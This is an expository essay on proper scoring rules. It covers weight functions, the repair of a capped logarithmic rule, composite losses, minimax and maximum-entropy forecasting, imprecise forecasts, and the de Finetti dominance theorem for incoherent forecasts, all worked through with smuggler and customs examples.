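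Kleinberg and colleagues use the same decomposition. Every bounded rule is a mixture of threshold rules with a limited total weight, so they can check a long run of forecasts against threshold rules alone. *Next-Token Prediction and Regret Minimization* (2026) checks only a grid of evenly spaced thresholds.

### Building a rule for particular users

Doctors often know roughly where the relevant thresholds are. If a follow-up test is cheap and a missed cancer is fatal, a doctor orders the test at a low probability, and mistaking a probability of 0.6 for 0.8 hardly matters to her. *Weighted Brier Score* (2024) therefore recommends choosing an asymmetric w to match this knowledge. Some evaluation measures imply a w even if their users never chose one. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) recounts how the statistician David Hand rediscovered proper rules as mixtures of costs.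 He then showed that, for a calibrated classifier, the area under the ROC curve, a popular measure of how well a classifier ranks cases, is also such a mixture, and an undesirable one.

Suppose instead that false alarms are the greater worry, so you want users with high thresholds to count more. Take w(c) = c. The integrals give

ℓ(q, 0) = ∫ c² dc from 0 to q = q³/3

ℓ(q, 1) = ∫ (1 − c)·c dc from q to 1 = 1/6 − q²/2 + q³/3

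For this rule, ℓ₀′(q)/q = q²/q = q, and −ℓ₁′(q)/(1 − q) = (q − q²)/(1 − q) = q. The ratios are equal and positive for 0 < q < 1, so the rule is strictly proper. Its Bayes risk is p(1 − p²)/6. A forecaster loses 1/3 if she says 1 and the event doesn't happen, and 1/6 if she says 0 and it does. Overstating a probability of 0.8 by 0.1 adds 0.0043 to her expected loss, and overstating a probability of 0.1 by the same amount adds 0.0008. Under the Brier rule, both would add 0.01.

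Buja and colleagues use the two-parameter family of weights c^(α−1)·(1 − c)^(β−1). Apart from constant factors, it includes the Brier rule (α = β = 1), the logarithmic rule (α = β = 0) and boosting loss (α = β = −½). The rule just built has α = 2 and β = 1. For a user who acts at 0.25, they suggest α = 1 and β = 3, because the average threshold under these weights is α/(α + β) when both parameters are positive. They expect this tailoring to help rigid models more than flexible ones. A straight-line model, for example, can't fit the probabilities well everywhere, so the weights determine where it will be accurate.

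You can also start from the loss for one outcome and derive the loss for the other. Suppose a forecasting contest sets the loss at 1 − q when the event happens. This fixes the weights as w(q) = 1/(1 − q), so the loss when the event doesn't happen must be the integral of c/(1 − c) from 0 to q, which is −ln(1 − q) − q. The resulting rule is strictly proper, whereas using q for the second loss would give absolute loss, which is improper. However, a forecaster who reports 1 and is wrong now has an infinite loss.

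### Auditing a capped logarithmic rule

Suppose a forecasting site uses the logarithmic rule but caps each loss at −ln 0.01, or about 4.605, to avoid infinite losses. A forecaster who gives 0.001 to something that happens then loses the same amount as one who gave it 0.01. The cap seems to affect only extreme forecasts.

The rule passes the test between 0.01 and 0.99, with the usual logarithmic weights. Below 0.01, ℓ₁ is constant at the cap, so its derivative is zero and the first ratio is 0. But ℓ₀ is still −ln(1 − q), so the second ratio is 1/(q(1 − q)), which is more than 100. Lowering the report below 0.01 still slightly reduces the loss if the event doesn't happen, and no longer increases it if the event does.

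A forecaster who believes the probability is 0.005 should therefore report 0. Her expected loss is then 0.005 × 4.605 = 0.0230. If she reports 0.005 instead, she also loses −ln 0.995 when the event doesn't happen, which raises her expected loss to 0.0280.

The cap also distorts reports outside the region where the test fails. Someone who believes the probability is 0.02 expects to lose 0.0980 if she reports 0.02 and 0.0921 if she reports 0. The two expected losses are equal at a belief of about 0.027. Anyone with a lower belief does best to report 0, and by symmetry anyone with a belief above about 0.973 does best to report 1. The cap therefore affects reports about events nearly three times as likely as the one-in-a-hundred events it seems to concern.

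The weights also suggest a repair. Below 0.01 the capped ℓ₁ is flat, so w must be zero there and ℓ₀ must be flat too. The site can get this by clipping the forecast instead of the loss. It replaces any report below 0.01 with 0.01 and any report above 0.99 with 0.99, then applies the ordinary logarithmic rule. The largest possible loss is still 4.605. A forecaster who believes 0.005 now expects to lose 0.0330 whichever number she reports from 0 to 0.01, and more if she reports anything higher. The clipped rule is proper but not strictly proper, since reports of 0.001 and 0.01 receive the same loss.

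### From raw scores to probabilities

Statistical models rarely produce a probability directly. A typical model adds up evidence into a raw score v, which can be any real number. A *link function* ψ turns a probability q into a score ψ(q), and its inverse turns a score back into a probability. The most common link is the log-odds, ψ(q) = ln(q/(1 − q)), whose inverse is q = 1/(1 + e^(−v)). With this link, a score of 0 corresponds to a probability of 0.5, and a score of 2 to about 0.88.

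A *composite loss* converts the score v into a probability and applies a proper rule to the result. With the log-odds link, the logarithmic rule becomes ln(1 + e^(−v)) if the event happens and ln(1 + e^v) if it doesn't, which is the loss in ordinary logistic regression. If the model can produce any score for each case, the link affects how easily a computer finds the best probabilities but doesn't change what they are.

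You can sometimes derive a proper rule from a loss designed for raw scores. If a score v has loss ℓ₁(v) when the event happens and ℓ₀(v) when it doesn't, the score corresponds to the probability q = ℓ₀′(v)/(ℓ₀′(v) − ℓ₁′(v)). Boosting uses the exponential loss, with ℓ₁(v) = e^(−v) and ℓ₀(v) = e^v, so q = 1/(1 + e^(−2v)). Buja and colleagues substitute the matching score, v = ½ ln(q/(1 − q)), into the exponential loss to get the boosting loss in the table.

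The method fails for the *hinge loss*, which is used in support vector machines, a family of classifiers. For a score v, the loss is max(0, 1 − v) if the event happens and max(0, 1 + v) if it doesn't. The formula gives 0.5 for every score between −1 and 1, so the score carries no information about the probability. In that range the hinge loss is twice the absolute loss of a forecast of (1 + v)/2, and the absolute loss isn't proper.

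Computers usually fit a model by adjusting it in small steps that reduce the total loss. The method is more reliable if the loss is convex in the score, meaning that its graph never bends downward. If the score is also a weighted sum of the inputs, as in logistic regression, a convex loss can't trap the computer at a point that is only locally best. Whether a composite loss is convex depends on w and ψ together. Let k(q) = w(q)/ψ′(q). The slopes of the two losses with respect to the score are −(1 − q)·k(q) and q·k(q), and both losses are convex exactly when

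−1/q ≤ k′(q)/k(q) ≤ 1/(1 − q)

for all q between 0 and 1.

The easiest way to satisfy this is to make k constant by choosing the link whose slope is w. This is the *canonical link*, ψ(q) = −L′(q). The slope of the loss with respect to ψ is then q − 1 if the event happens and q if it doesn't, which is the forecast minus the outcome. The canonical link is the log-odds for the logarithmic rule and q²/2 (up to a constant) for the rule with w(c) = c. The latter rule is convex in q²/2 but not in the probability itself, because ℓ₁ bends downward below 0.5. A canonical link may cover only a limited range, however. Here scores must stay between 0 and 0.5, so a model that can produce 0.7 also needs a way to handle scores outside that range.

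The Brier rule is often paired with the log-odds link, but the resulting loss is not convex. Here k(q) = 2q(1 − q), and the condition holds only for q between 1/3 and 2/3. The model gets almost no correction when it is confidently wrong. If it gives probability 0.01 to an event that happens, the slope of the loss is −0.0196, compared with −0.99 under the logarithmic rule.

If the score is the probability itself, k equals w. If the rule is scaled so that w(0.5) = 1, convexity requires w(q) to lie between 1/(2q) and 1/(2(1 − q)). Reid and Williamson claimed in 2010 that these bounds are also sufficient for convexity. Williamson, Vernet and Reid (2016) corrected this in *Composite Multiclass Losses*, because convexity also depends on the slope of w. At q = 0.8, for example, the bounds allow any w from 0.625 to 2.5, but a w that rose from 1 to 2 between q = 0.80 and q = 0.81 would violate convexity.

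### Three or more outcomes

The derivative test also works with more than two outcomes, but it is laborious. Vernet, Williamson and Reid proved this in an earlier paper of the same name (2011). The test uses pairs of forecasts, p and r, that each give some outcome probability 0, and the forecasts on the straight line between them. Suppose a yes/no event decides whether the outcome is drawn from r or p. Each forecast on the line then corresponds to a probability for that event, and its loss in each case is its expected loss under r or under p. The original rule is proper exactly when the yes/no rule on every such line is proper.

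The weight function over thresholds doesn't extend to events with three outcomes. For yes/no events, the threshold rules are the basic rules, the ones you can't split into a sum of two genuinely different proper rules. Each threshold has one, and its Bayes risk is a tent with a single corner. With three outcomes, the forecasts fill a triangle, and the Bayes risk is a roof over it. Some roofs with many creases can't be split into simpler ones, because changing the pitch of one panel forces changes in its neighbours, and the network of creases can be as complicated as you like. Williamson and colleagues show that every fair proper rule is a limit of basic rules. You can find a single basic rule as close as you like to the three-outcome Brier rule, so a list of all the basic rules is hardly simpler than a list of all the proper ones.

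Kleinberg and colleagues also show that, for four or more outcomes, no family described by finitely many parameters (with a mild smoothness condition) can generate every bounded proper rule by mixing. This rules out the shortcut of checking forecasts against threshold rules. According to *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses* (2025), which studies how to learn one predictor that does well under many losses at once, it is an open question whether efficient methods exist for three or more outcomes.

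You can still build some many-outcome rules from yes/no ones. For each pair of outcomes that includes the one that occurred, Vernet and colleagues rescale the two forecast probabilities to add up to 1 and apply a yes/no rule. They then add up the losses across pairs. Suppose every pair uses the yes/no Brier rule and the forecast is 0.5 for sun, 0.3 for cloud and 0.2 for rain. If it is sunny, sun's share is 0.625 against cloud and 0.714 against rain, so the loss is 0.375² + 0.286², or about 0.22. If it rains, the loss is about 0.87. The total is proper because the rescaled probabilities are the right ones to report for a pair, given that one of its two outcomes occurred.

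## Making one forecast against the worst outcome

A proper scoring rule gives a forecaster no reason to report anything other than the probability she believes. Suppose the customs service must post one forecast for tonight but has no probability it trusts, because the smuggler decides whether to sail. It can still report the *minimax forecast*, the one whose worst possible loss is smallest, though this usually differs from the honest report.

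Suppose an officer privately believes the boat has a 0.9 probability of landing, and we score her with the yes/no Brier loss. If she reports 0.9, she loses 0.01 when the boat lands and 0.81 when it doesn't. If she reports 0.5, she loses 0.25 either way. By her own belief, her expected loss is 0.09 if she reports honestly and 0.25 if she reports 0.5. Reporting 0.5 therefore raises her expected loss by 0.16 but lowers her worst possible loss from 0.81 to 0.25. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much she trusts the 0.9, and properness has no bearing on that.

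### The peak of the Bayes risk

The slope of the Bayes risk curve shows where the safe report lies. As in the quick test for smooth rules, it equals the difference between the two losses:

ℓ(q, 1) − ℓ(q, 0) = L′(q)

An adversary makes the event happen if that gives the forecaster the larger loss, and prevents it if that does. The two losses are equal only where the Bayes risk curve is flat, which is at its peak. The tangent there is horizontal, so both losses equal the height of the peak. Chambers, Healy and Lambert (2019), in *Proper Scoring Rules with General Preferences*, prove the same for any number of outcomes. If the peak lies at a forecast that gives every outcome a positive probability, that forecast has the same loss whatever happens.

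No other report has a smaller worst loss. The line for any report lies on or above the curve, so where the curve peaks, the line is at least as high as the peak. The line's height there is a weighted average of the heights of its two ends, so at least one end, and therefore the worst loss, is at least as high as the peak. Under a strictly proper rule, the line for any other report passes strictly above the peak, so that report's worst loss is larger.

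The Brier, logarithmic and spherical rules treat the two outcomes alike, so the minimax forecast for each is 0.5, with losses of 0.25, 0.693 and 0.293. If a rule treats the outcomes differently, its minimax forecast can be elsewhere. For example, the rule with weights w(c) = c gives a loss of 1/6 − q²/2 + q³/3 if the event happens and q³/3 if it doesn't. These are equal when q² = 1/3, so the minimax forecast is about 0.577 and its loss is 0.064. A forecast of 0.5 would lose 0.083 if the event happened. *Elicitation for sets of probabilities and distributions* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, 2025) uses this rule multiplied by six as an example, which has the same minimax forecast and a loss of 0.385.

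Adding an amount that depends only on the outcome also changes the minimax forecast, even though it never changes an honest forecaster's report. Suppose the service's loss is the Brier loss plus 1 whenever the boat lands. The Bayes risk becomes p(2 − p), which is highest at p = 1, so the minimax forecast is now 1. Its loss is 1 whether or not the boat lands.

A smuggler who reads a minimax forecast before sailing can't use it to increase the service's loss, which is the same whether or not the smuggler sails. For the same reason, the service doesn't need a secret random draw tonight, though one can help over many nights. If its program picks 0.3 or 0.7 with equal chance, its expected Brier loss is 0.29 whatever the smuggler does, compared with 0.25 for a forecast of 0.5. In general, the expected loss line of a random forecast is the average of several tangents, and under a strictly proper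 rule it lies strictly above the curve. Lowering this line without tilting it until it touches the curve gives the line of a single report that loses less in both cases.

The right-or-wrong rule is not strictly proper, and randomizing the forecast can help under it. If a report of exactly 0.5 counts as a prediction that the event will happen, an adversary who sees the forecast can always choose the outcome that gives a loss of 1. If the forecaster instead chooses between 0.4 and 0.6 by a secret coin toss, the expected loss is 0.5 whichever outcome the adversary chooses.

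### An adversary with limited choices

Suppose a reliable informant tells the service that the smuggler uses a random device to decide whether to sail, and that his probability p of sailing is at most 0.3, but can't give the exact figure. The expected Brier loss of a report q is q² + p(1 − 2q), so a report of 0.3 has an expected loss of 0.09 + 0.4p, which is never more than 0.21. The maximum expected loss is higher for the other reports the service might consider: 0.22 for either 0.2 or 0.4, and 0.25 for 0.5. Schervish and colleagues prove the general result for continuous, strictly proper scoring rules for yes/no events. If the known range of probabilities includes the forecast that equalises the losses, the safest report is that forecast. Otherwise it is the end of the range nearest to that forecast.

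With three or more outcomes, the known range becomes a set of distributions, usually written Γ. The adversary may pick any distribution in Γ, and the forecaster may report any distribution to minimize her worst-case expected loss. In *Game Theory, Maximum Entropy, Minimum Discrepancy and Robust Bayesian Decision Theory*, Grünwald and Dawid (2004) solve this problem for a wide class of loss functions. Under mild conditions, the best forecast is the distribution in Γ with the highest Bayes risk.

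For the logarithmic rule, the Bayes risk is Shannon's entropy, so the result offers a reason to follow the *maximum entropy principle*. This principle, which the physicist E. T. Jaynes promoted from 1957, recommends choosing the distribution with the highest Shannon entropy among all those that fit the known facts. Its supporters and critics have long argued about why anyone should follow it. Grünwald and Dawid answer that this distribution gives a forecaster who faces the logarithmic loss the best protection against the worst case, an idea they trace back at least to work by Topsøe in 1979. A forecaster who faces a different loss should maximise the Bayes risk for that loss instead of Shannon's entropy.

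### The saddle-point argument

Write S(P, Q) for the expected loss of forecast Q when the outcome follows distribution P. A *saddle point* is a pair, P\* from Γ and a forecast Q\*, at which neither side gains by changing its choice alone:

(a) S(P\*, Q\*) ≤ S(P\*, Q) for every forecast Q

(b) S(P\*, Q\*) ≥ S(P, Q\*) for every P in Γ

Let H be the expected loss at this pair. Then the argument runs as follows.

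1. By (a), Q\* is a best reply to P\*, so H is the lowest expected loss attainable under P\*. That is the Bayes risk L(P\*).
2. **Properness enters here.** Under a strictly proper rule, the only best reply to P\* is to report P\*. So Q\* and P\* are the same distribution.
3. P\* has the highest Bayes risk in Γ. For any P in Γ, L(P) is at most S(P, Q\*), because L(P) is the lowest loss attainable under P, and by (b) S(P, Q\*) is at most H.
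4. Q\* is the minimax forecast. By (b), its expected loss is never more than H for any distribution in Γ. By (a), every other forecast has an expected loss of at least H against P\* alone.

Steps 1, 3 and 4 hold for any loss function. If the loss is not proper, though, the forecaster still has to find the best reply to P\*, which may be very different from P\* itself. Suppose she knows that p lies between 0.6 and 0.8 and is scored by absolute loss. The probability with the highest Bayes risk is 0.6, but the safest report is 1, whose expected loss is at most 0.4. A report of 0.6 could have an expected loss of 0.48.

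A saddle point need not exist without conditions on Γ. The set must be *convex*, meaning that if the adversary can use two distributions, he can also toss a coin to choose between them. If the Bayes risk L is smooth, you can see from its tangents why this is enough. Let P\* be the distribution in Γ where L is highest, and consider the straight line from P\* to any other P in Γ. Convexity keeps the line inside Γ, so L can't rise at the start of it. The tangent plane at P\* has the same slope there, so it can't rise along the line either, and its height above P is at most L(P\*). That height is the expected loss of reporting P\* when the truth is P, so condition (b) holds, and condition (a) is properness.

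For curves with corners, Grünwald and Dawid rely on a version of John von Neumann's *minimax theorem* of 1928. If the adversary has to announce his distribution first, the forecaster replies with the best forecast, so he picks the P with the highest L(P). If she has to announce her forecast first, she can do no better and might do worse. By the theorem, the two orders give the same expected loss if Γ is convex and closed, the number of outcomes is finite, and the losses are bounded.

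*Closed* means that Γ includes its own limits. If the informant had put the smuggler's probability strictly below 0.3, no distribution in Γ would have the highest Bayes risk. The forecaster should still report 0.3, which lies just outside Γ. The logarithmic loss is unbounded and needs separate theorems with further conditions, which Grünwald and Dawid also prove.

In practice, the most important condition is that Γ, the set of possible distributions, is convex. Suppose the smuggler is either a cautious man who sails with probability 0.1 or a bold man who sails with probability 0.8. Under the Brier rule, 0.8 has the higher Bayes risk (0.16 against 0.09), but a report of 0.8 has an expected loss of 0.58 if the cautious man is in charge. The safest report is 0.5, which has an expected loss of 0.25 in both cases. It is the mixture of the two probabilities with the highest Bayes risk. Adding all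 the mixtures to Γ makes it convex and never changes a report's worst-case expected loss, because expected loss is linear in the true distribution.

### Three outcomes with a known mean

Suppose the outcome is 1, 2 or 3, and the forecaster knows only that its mean is 2.5. If outcome 1 has probability t, outcomes 2 and 3 must have probabilities 0.5 − 2t and 0.5 + t. The adversary therefore chooses only t, which can be anything from 0 to 0.25.

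Under the Brier rule, the forecaster minimizes the sum of squared probabilities, 6t² − t + 0.5, which is lowest at t = 1/12. Under the logarithmic rule, the forecaster maximizes entropy, which requires probabilities that grow by a constant factor from one outcome to the next. For a mean of 2.5, that factor is about 2.303. The table gives both forecasts.

| Rule | Safest forecast for 1, 2, 3 | Loss if 1, 2 or 3 occurs | Worst expected loss |
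|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.083, 0.333, 0.583 | 1.292, 0.792, 0.292 | 0.542 |
| Logarithmic | 0.116, 0.268, 0.616 | 2.152, 1.318, 0.484 | 0.901 |

In each row, the loss falls by the same amount with each step up in the outcome, by 0.5 for the Brier rule and 0.834 for the logarithmic one. Because the loss is linear in the outcome, its expected value depends only on the mean, so the forecaster's expected loss is the same whichever t the adversary chooses. Grünwald and Dawid use this to find the safest forecast. When the forecaster knows the mean of some quantity, they look for a forecast whose losses are a linear function of that quantity.

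The safest forecast depends on the scoring rule. If the Brier forecaster used the forecast that is safest under the logarithmic rule, the adversary could avoid 1 and split his choices evenly between 2 and 3, which would raise her expected loss from 0.542 to 0.581. If the logarithmic forecaster used the safest Brier forecast, he could play 1 a quarter of the time and 3 otherwise, which would raise her expected loss from 0.901 to 1.025. But someone who believed the probabilities were 0.25, 0 and 0.75 would report them under both rules, as under any strictly proper rule.

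The rules differ more sharply when the mean is more extreme. For a mean of 2.8, the linear Brier solution would give outcome 1 a negative probability. The safest legitimate forecast is then 0, 0.2 and 0.8, which treats outcome 1 as impossible even though it isn't. This is safe because an adversary who played 1 would also have to play 3 more often to keep the mean at 2.8, and the forecaster scores well on 3. The logarithmic rule gives an infinite penalty if an outcome with forecast probability 0 occurs, so its safest forecast gives outcome 1 a probability of about 0.026.

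### Where maximum entropy misleads

Grünwald and Dawid say that they neither advocate nor criticise these methods. They warn that worst-case reasoning has well-known problems and that maximum entropy conflicts with the usual way of learning from evidence. A referee of their paper remarked that, instead of resolving this conflict, Grünwald and Dawid "spread it to a new level of abstraction and generality".

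The example with a mean of 2.5 shows the conflict. Suppose the forecaster has settled on the Brier answer and then learns that the outcome isn't 1. Conditioning her forecast on this news gives 0.364 for outcome 2 and 0.636 for outcome 3. If she instead conditions every distribution in Γ on the news and looks for the safest forecast again, she gets 0.5 for each. This is because the distribution with t = 0 now gives 0.5 to each outcome, which is the most uncertain a forecast of two outcomes can be.

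The protection also depends on the facts being correct. If the mean is actually 2, the Brier forecast in the table has an expected loss of 0.792. A forecaster who knew nothing and gave each outcome a probability of 1/3 would always have a loss of 0.667.

Rules that aren't strictly proper need extra care, because P\* then has several best replies and some of them are unsafe. Under the right-or-wrong rule, if the mean must be 2.5, the distribution with the highest Bayes risk gives 0 to outcome 1 and 0.5 to each of the others. If the forecaster reports this distribution and the rule splits the credit for the tie, the adversary can play outcome 1 a quarter of the time and outcome 3 otherwise, for an expected loss of 0.625. If she ranks outcome 3 first instead, her expected loss is at most 0.5.

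Some people will also find the safe forecast oddly pessimistic. In the example with the informant, the service reports 0.3, the top of the range, because even a forecaster who knew the probability was 0.3 would have an expected loss of 0.21. Grünwald and Dawid point out that it is often more natural to guard against the divergence, which is the extra loss from not knowing the distribution. Under the Brier rule the service should then report 0.15, and its expected loss is at most 0.0225 more than that of someone who knew the smuggler's probability. Under the logarithmic rule it should report about 0.115. Grünwald and Dawid prove a minimax theorem for this problem too. The smallest worst-case divergence equals the largest expected reduction in loss that a forecaster with some prior belief about the distribution could get from learning which one is in use.

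### Forecasters who fear the worst

The same forecasts appear when economists pay people with a proper rule to reveal their beliefs. Some people have no single probability to reveal. In a standard model of *ambiguity aversion*, the dislike of unknown odds, a person has a set of probabilities in mind and judges each option by its worst expected payoff over that set. Chambers and colleagues point out that under a strictly proper rule, such a person reports the probability in her set with the highest Bayes risk, as Grünwald and Dawid's result implies.

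If a forecaster's range for the probability is 0.6 to 0.8, she reports 0.6 under the Brier rule. If her range is 0.3 to 0.8, she reports 0.5. She would also report 0.5 if she were sure the probability was 0.5 or had no idea at all, so an experimenter who sees that report can't tell these cases apart.

An extra penalty on one outcome can distinguish a person whose probabilities range from 0.3 to 0.8 from a person who is sure of 0.5. If the penalty adds 1 to the loss whenever the event happens, the Bayes risk increases with the event's probability, and the first person reports 0.8. If it adds 1 whenever the event doesn't happen, the Bayes risk decreases with the probability, and she reports 0.3. The second person reports 0.5 both times. Chambers and colleagues note that an experimenter can recover a person's whole set of probabilities by varying the direction in which the Bayes risk rises.

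The main theorem covers a much wider range of people, including those who are merely risk-averse. Its central idea is to imagine that the person can buy claims that each pay 1 if a particular outcome occurs, at prices given by a distribution p. Let G(p, w) be the greatest satisfaction she could reach with wealth w at those prices, and let V(p) be the expected payoff of an honest forecaster who believes p, which is the negative of the Bayes risk. The person's optimal report is the p that minimises G(p, V(p)).

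A risk-neutral person with a single belief could gain without limit by betting at any prices that differ from her belief, so G is infinite everywhere except at that belief, and she reports it. A person who cares only about the worst outcome wouldn't bet at any prices, so G is w, and she reports the minimax forecast, which is the distribution that minimises V. Risk-averse people fall between these two extremes.

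Under the logarithmic rule, forecasters whose risk aversion doesn't depend on their wealth report probabilities proportional to their true beliefs raised to the power 1/(1 + Cα), where α measures their risk aversion and C the size of the payments. When Cα = 1, someone who believes one of two outcomes has probability 0.9 reports 0.75. As the payments grow, her report approaches 0.5.

At ordinary stakes, forecasters shade their reports only modestly. With a fairly high estimate of risk aversion (α = 0.01 per dollar) and a quadratic rule that pays between $0 and $10, the probability they report for each outcome is within about 10% of the one they believe. Chambers and colleagues also show that the quadratic rule minimises the worst misreport among smooth yes/no rules that penalise small lies at least as strongly as it does.

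### Forecasts that are ranges

If the safe number depends on the rule, a forecaster who doesn't know which loss her readers face might prefer to give them her whole range, such as "between 20% and 30%". Researchers have therefore looked for a rule that scores a set of probabilities, called an *imprecise* forecast, and rewards the forecaster for reporting it honestly. According to *Scoring Imprecise Credences* (Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, 2016), Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane showed in 2012 that no such rule can be strictly proper.

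The tangent picture shows why, under a continuous yes/no rule that rewards truthful reports of a single belief, a range is never the only best report. A range has one loss if the event happens and another if it doesn't, so it corresponds to a straight line, just as a single number does. If that line dips below the Bayes risk curve anywhere, someone with a single belief does better by reporting the range than by telling the truth. If it touches the curve without dipping below it, it is the tangent for some single number, and the range has the same losses as that number. If it stays above the curve, lowering it as before gives a single number with a smaller loss in both cases.

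Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler respond by weakening the requirement that every coherent set of beliefs be strictly more accurate than its rivals by its own estimate. They describe all the accuracy measures that satisfy the weaker version.

Schervish and colleagues keep the ordinary rules but ask which single-number forecasts a person considers acceptable, rather than scoring a range. Suppose she thinks the probability is either 0.2 or 0.7. If she accepts every forecast that is best under at least one of her probabilities, she accepts only 0.2 and 0.7. If she rejects a forecast only when a single other forecast does better under both probabilities, she accepts everything from 0.2 to 0.7. Both results are the same for every strictly proper rule. If she goes by the worst case, she accepts one number, which depends on the rule.

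Fröhlich and Williamson (2024), in *Scoring Rules and Calibration for Imprecise Probabilities*, argue that earlier attempts to score ranges of probabilities failed because they scored each range in isolation. Fröhlich and Williamson instead evaluate a range by the decisions someone makes with it under a particular loss function, on data whose probabilities vary, such as tosses of coins with different biases. When the loss function is fixed in advance, they find the best forecast by Grünwald and Dawid's maximum entropy method. When the forecaster doesn't know the loss function, she may need to report a range. They also find that the forecast with the best score need not be calibrated, whereas with single probabilities it is.

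*Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (Singh, Chau and Muandet, 2025) adds the person who will use the forecast. If the user and the forecaster don't communicate, the impossibility result still holds, because the forecaster can't compare two reports when each is better under some of the forecaster's probabilities. The user can resolve this by announcing how she will aggregate a range, for instance by averaging or by taking the worst case. But a forecaster who knows the exact method can tailor the report to it. So the user announces only the probability that she will pick each method, then scores the report with a proper rule that depends on the method she picks. The combined rule is strictly proper for ranges.

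The random choice matters because a user who always takes the midpoint turns the ranges 0.2 to 0.8 and 0.4 to 0.6 into the same number, 0.5, and gives them the same score. If she might instead put more weight on the lower end, only the true range gives the right number under both methods. But the forecaster has to be willing to judge her own prospects by the user's method, and someone who always prepares for the worst may not be.

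## Forecasts on related events: what can be improved whatever happens

Under a strictly proper rule, a forecaster who posts one number for one event can't find another number that gives her a smaller loss both if the event happens and if it doesn't. But when she forecasts several logically connected events, some sets of forecasts can be replaced by another set that gives her a smaller loss however things turn out. She can then prefer the replacement without trusting any probability.

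Suppose the customs service posts two probabilities for tonight, one that the smuggler's boat will land at the cove and one that it will leave harbour. The boat can't land without leaving, so there are three possible cases. One clerk posts 0.95 for the landing and another, working separately, posts 0.55 for the departure. The table gives the total yes/no Brier loss for their forecasts and for two alternatives.

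| What the boat does | 0.95 and 0.55 | 0.60 and 0.90 | 0.75 and 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves and lands | 0.205 | 0.170 | 0.125 |
| Leaves but doesn't land | 1.105 | 0.370 | 0.625 |
| Stays in harbour | 1.205 | 1.170 | 1.125 |

Both alternatives beat the clerks' forecasts in every row. The first two pairs come from an example by Predd and colleagues, who prove that forecasts with the clerks' mistake can always be improved in this way.

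### The dominance theorem

A list of forecasts is *coherent* if a single probability distribution over the possible cases gives every event its forecast probability. Forecasts of 0.60 for a landing and 0.90 for a departure are coherent, because the boat could land with probability 0.6, leave without landing with probability 0.3 and stay in harbour with probability 0.1. The clerks' forecasts are incoherent, because no distribution makes a landing more likely than a departure.

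Take any continuous, strictly proper rule for yes/no events, and add up the losses over a finite list of events. The theorem has two parts:

- If a list of forecasts is incoherent, some coherent list has a smaller total loss in every possible case.
- If a list is coherent, every other list has a larger total loss in at least one possible case.

The second part follows from properness. A coherent list is the honest report of someone who believes the distribution behind it. Under that distribution, any other list has a larger expected loss, so it must have a larger loss in at least one case.

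The proof of the first part is geometric.

1. Plot each pair of forecasts as a point in a square, with the landing on one axis and the departure on the other. The three possible cases are the corners (1, 1), (0, 1) and (0, 0). The coherent forecasts are the weighted averages of these corners, so they fill a triangle. De Finetti proved the same for any finite number of events. The clerks' point, (0.95, 0.55), lies outside the triangle.
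2. By the identity derived from Savage's theorem, the total loss in each case is a fixed amount plus the divergence between that case's corner v and the forecast f (for the Brier rule, just the squared distance).
3. Let g be the coherent forecast with the smallest divergence d(g, f). This point is the *projection* of f onto the coherent set. For the clerks, it is (0.75, 0.75).
4. For every corner v, d(v, f) is at least d(v, g) + d(g, f). Under the Brier rule, this holds because the angle at g between f and v is at least a right angle. In general, moving g slightly towards v keeps it inside the coherent set, so the divergence from f can't start to fall. Its rate of change is exactly d(v, f) − d(v, g) − d(g, f), which therefore can't be negative.

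Replacing f with g therefore saves at least d(g, f) in every case. For the clerks, this minimum is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. They save exactly that much if the boat lands or stays in harbour, and 0.48 if it leaves without landing.

No other replacement for f guarantees as large a saving as g. Under the distribution behind g, switching from f to g saves d(g, f) in expectation. Switching to any other forecast saves less in expectation, so it must save less than d(g, f) in some case. For example, switching to the forecasts 0.60 and 0.90 guarantees a saving of only 0.035. *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (2024) measures how incoherent a set of beliefs is by the smallest loss between it and a coherent set.

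The projection depends on the scoring rule. Under the logarithmic rule, the best replacement for the clerks' forecasts is 0.828 for both events, which reduces the loss by at least 0.272 whatever happens. The proof for this rule needs an extra step because some losses are infinite. Suppose the clerks had posted 0.3 for the landing and 0 for the departure. The only coherent forecast with a finite divergence from this one gives both events probability 0, and its loss is also infinite if the boat leaves. Predd and colleagues avoid this tie by giving a little probability to the neglected cases. For instance, forecasts of 0.05 and 0.10 lose 0.157 if the boat stays in harbour, compared with the clerks' 0.357, and have a finite loss otherwise.

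### From de Finetti to Pruss

De Finetti treated forecasts as fair prices for tickets that pay 1 if the event happens, and called the forecasts coherent if no finite set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss. At the clerks' prices, a bookmaker can sell them a landing ticket for 0.95 and buy a departure ticket from them for 0.55, so they pay 0.40 overall. Since the boat can't land without leaving, the two tickets together never earn the clerks anything, and they lose at least 0.40. De Finetti also gave a second definition, which calls forecasts coherent if no rival forecasts have a Brier loss lower by at least some fixed margin in every case. He proved in 1974 that the two definitions agree.

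Lindley extended the result beyond the Brier rule in 1982. He showed that, for a broad class of rules, a forecast escapes domination exactly when a certain transformation of its numbers is coherent. Predd and colleagues complain that the transformation makes the theorem hard to interpret. Their version doesn't need it, because under a proper rule the forecasts themselves must be coherent to escape domination. In *Proper Scoring Rules, Dominated Forecasts, and Coherence*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane gave conditions under which strictly proper rules other than Brier's preserve the agreement between de Finetti's two definitions of coherence.

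If the rule is proper but not strictly proper, Predd and colleagues can still find a coherent forecast that never loses more than the incoherent one, but it may never lose less either. For example, the right-or-wrong rule gives forecasts of 0.95 and 0.55 the same losses as 0.75 and 0.75, because all four numbers are above 0.5.

The result does not require adding up the losses event by event. Richard Pettigrew announced a version for rules that score the whole list of forecasts at once, but his proof had flaws. Michael Nielsen found a correct proof, and Pruss (2021) independently found one in *Proper Scoring Rules and Domination*.

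Predd and colleagues also left open whether the rule must be continuous. According to Pruss (2021), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules*, it need not be, but some condition is necessary. His counterexample for two outcomes amounts to adding the spherical loss to the right-or-wrong loss, which gives a strictly proper rule that jumps at 0.5. Under this rule, every coherent forecast loses at least 1.293 if the outcome it ranked second occurs. Now suppose the rule assigns every incoherent forecast a loss of 0.8 whichever outcome occurs. Someone with coherent beliefs never expects to lose more than 0.793 by reporting them, so honest reporting still minimizes her expected loss. But no coherent forecast loses less than 0.8 under both outcomes, so the theorem fails.

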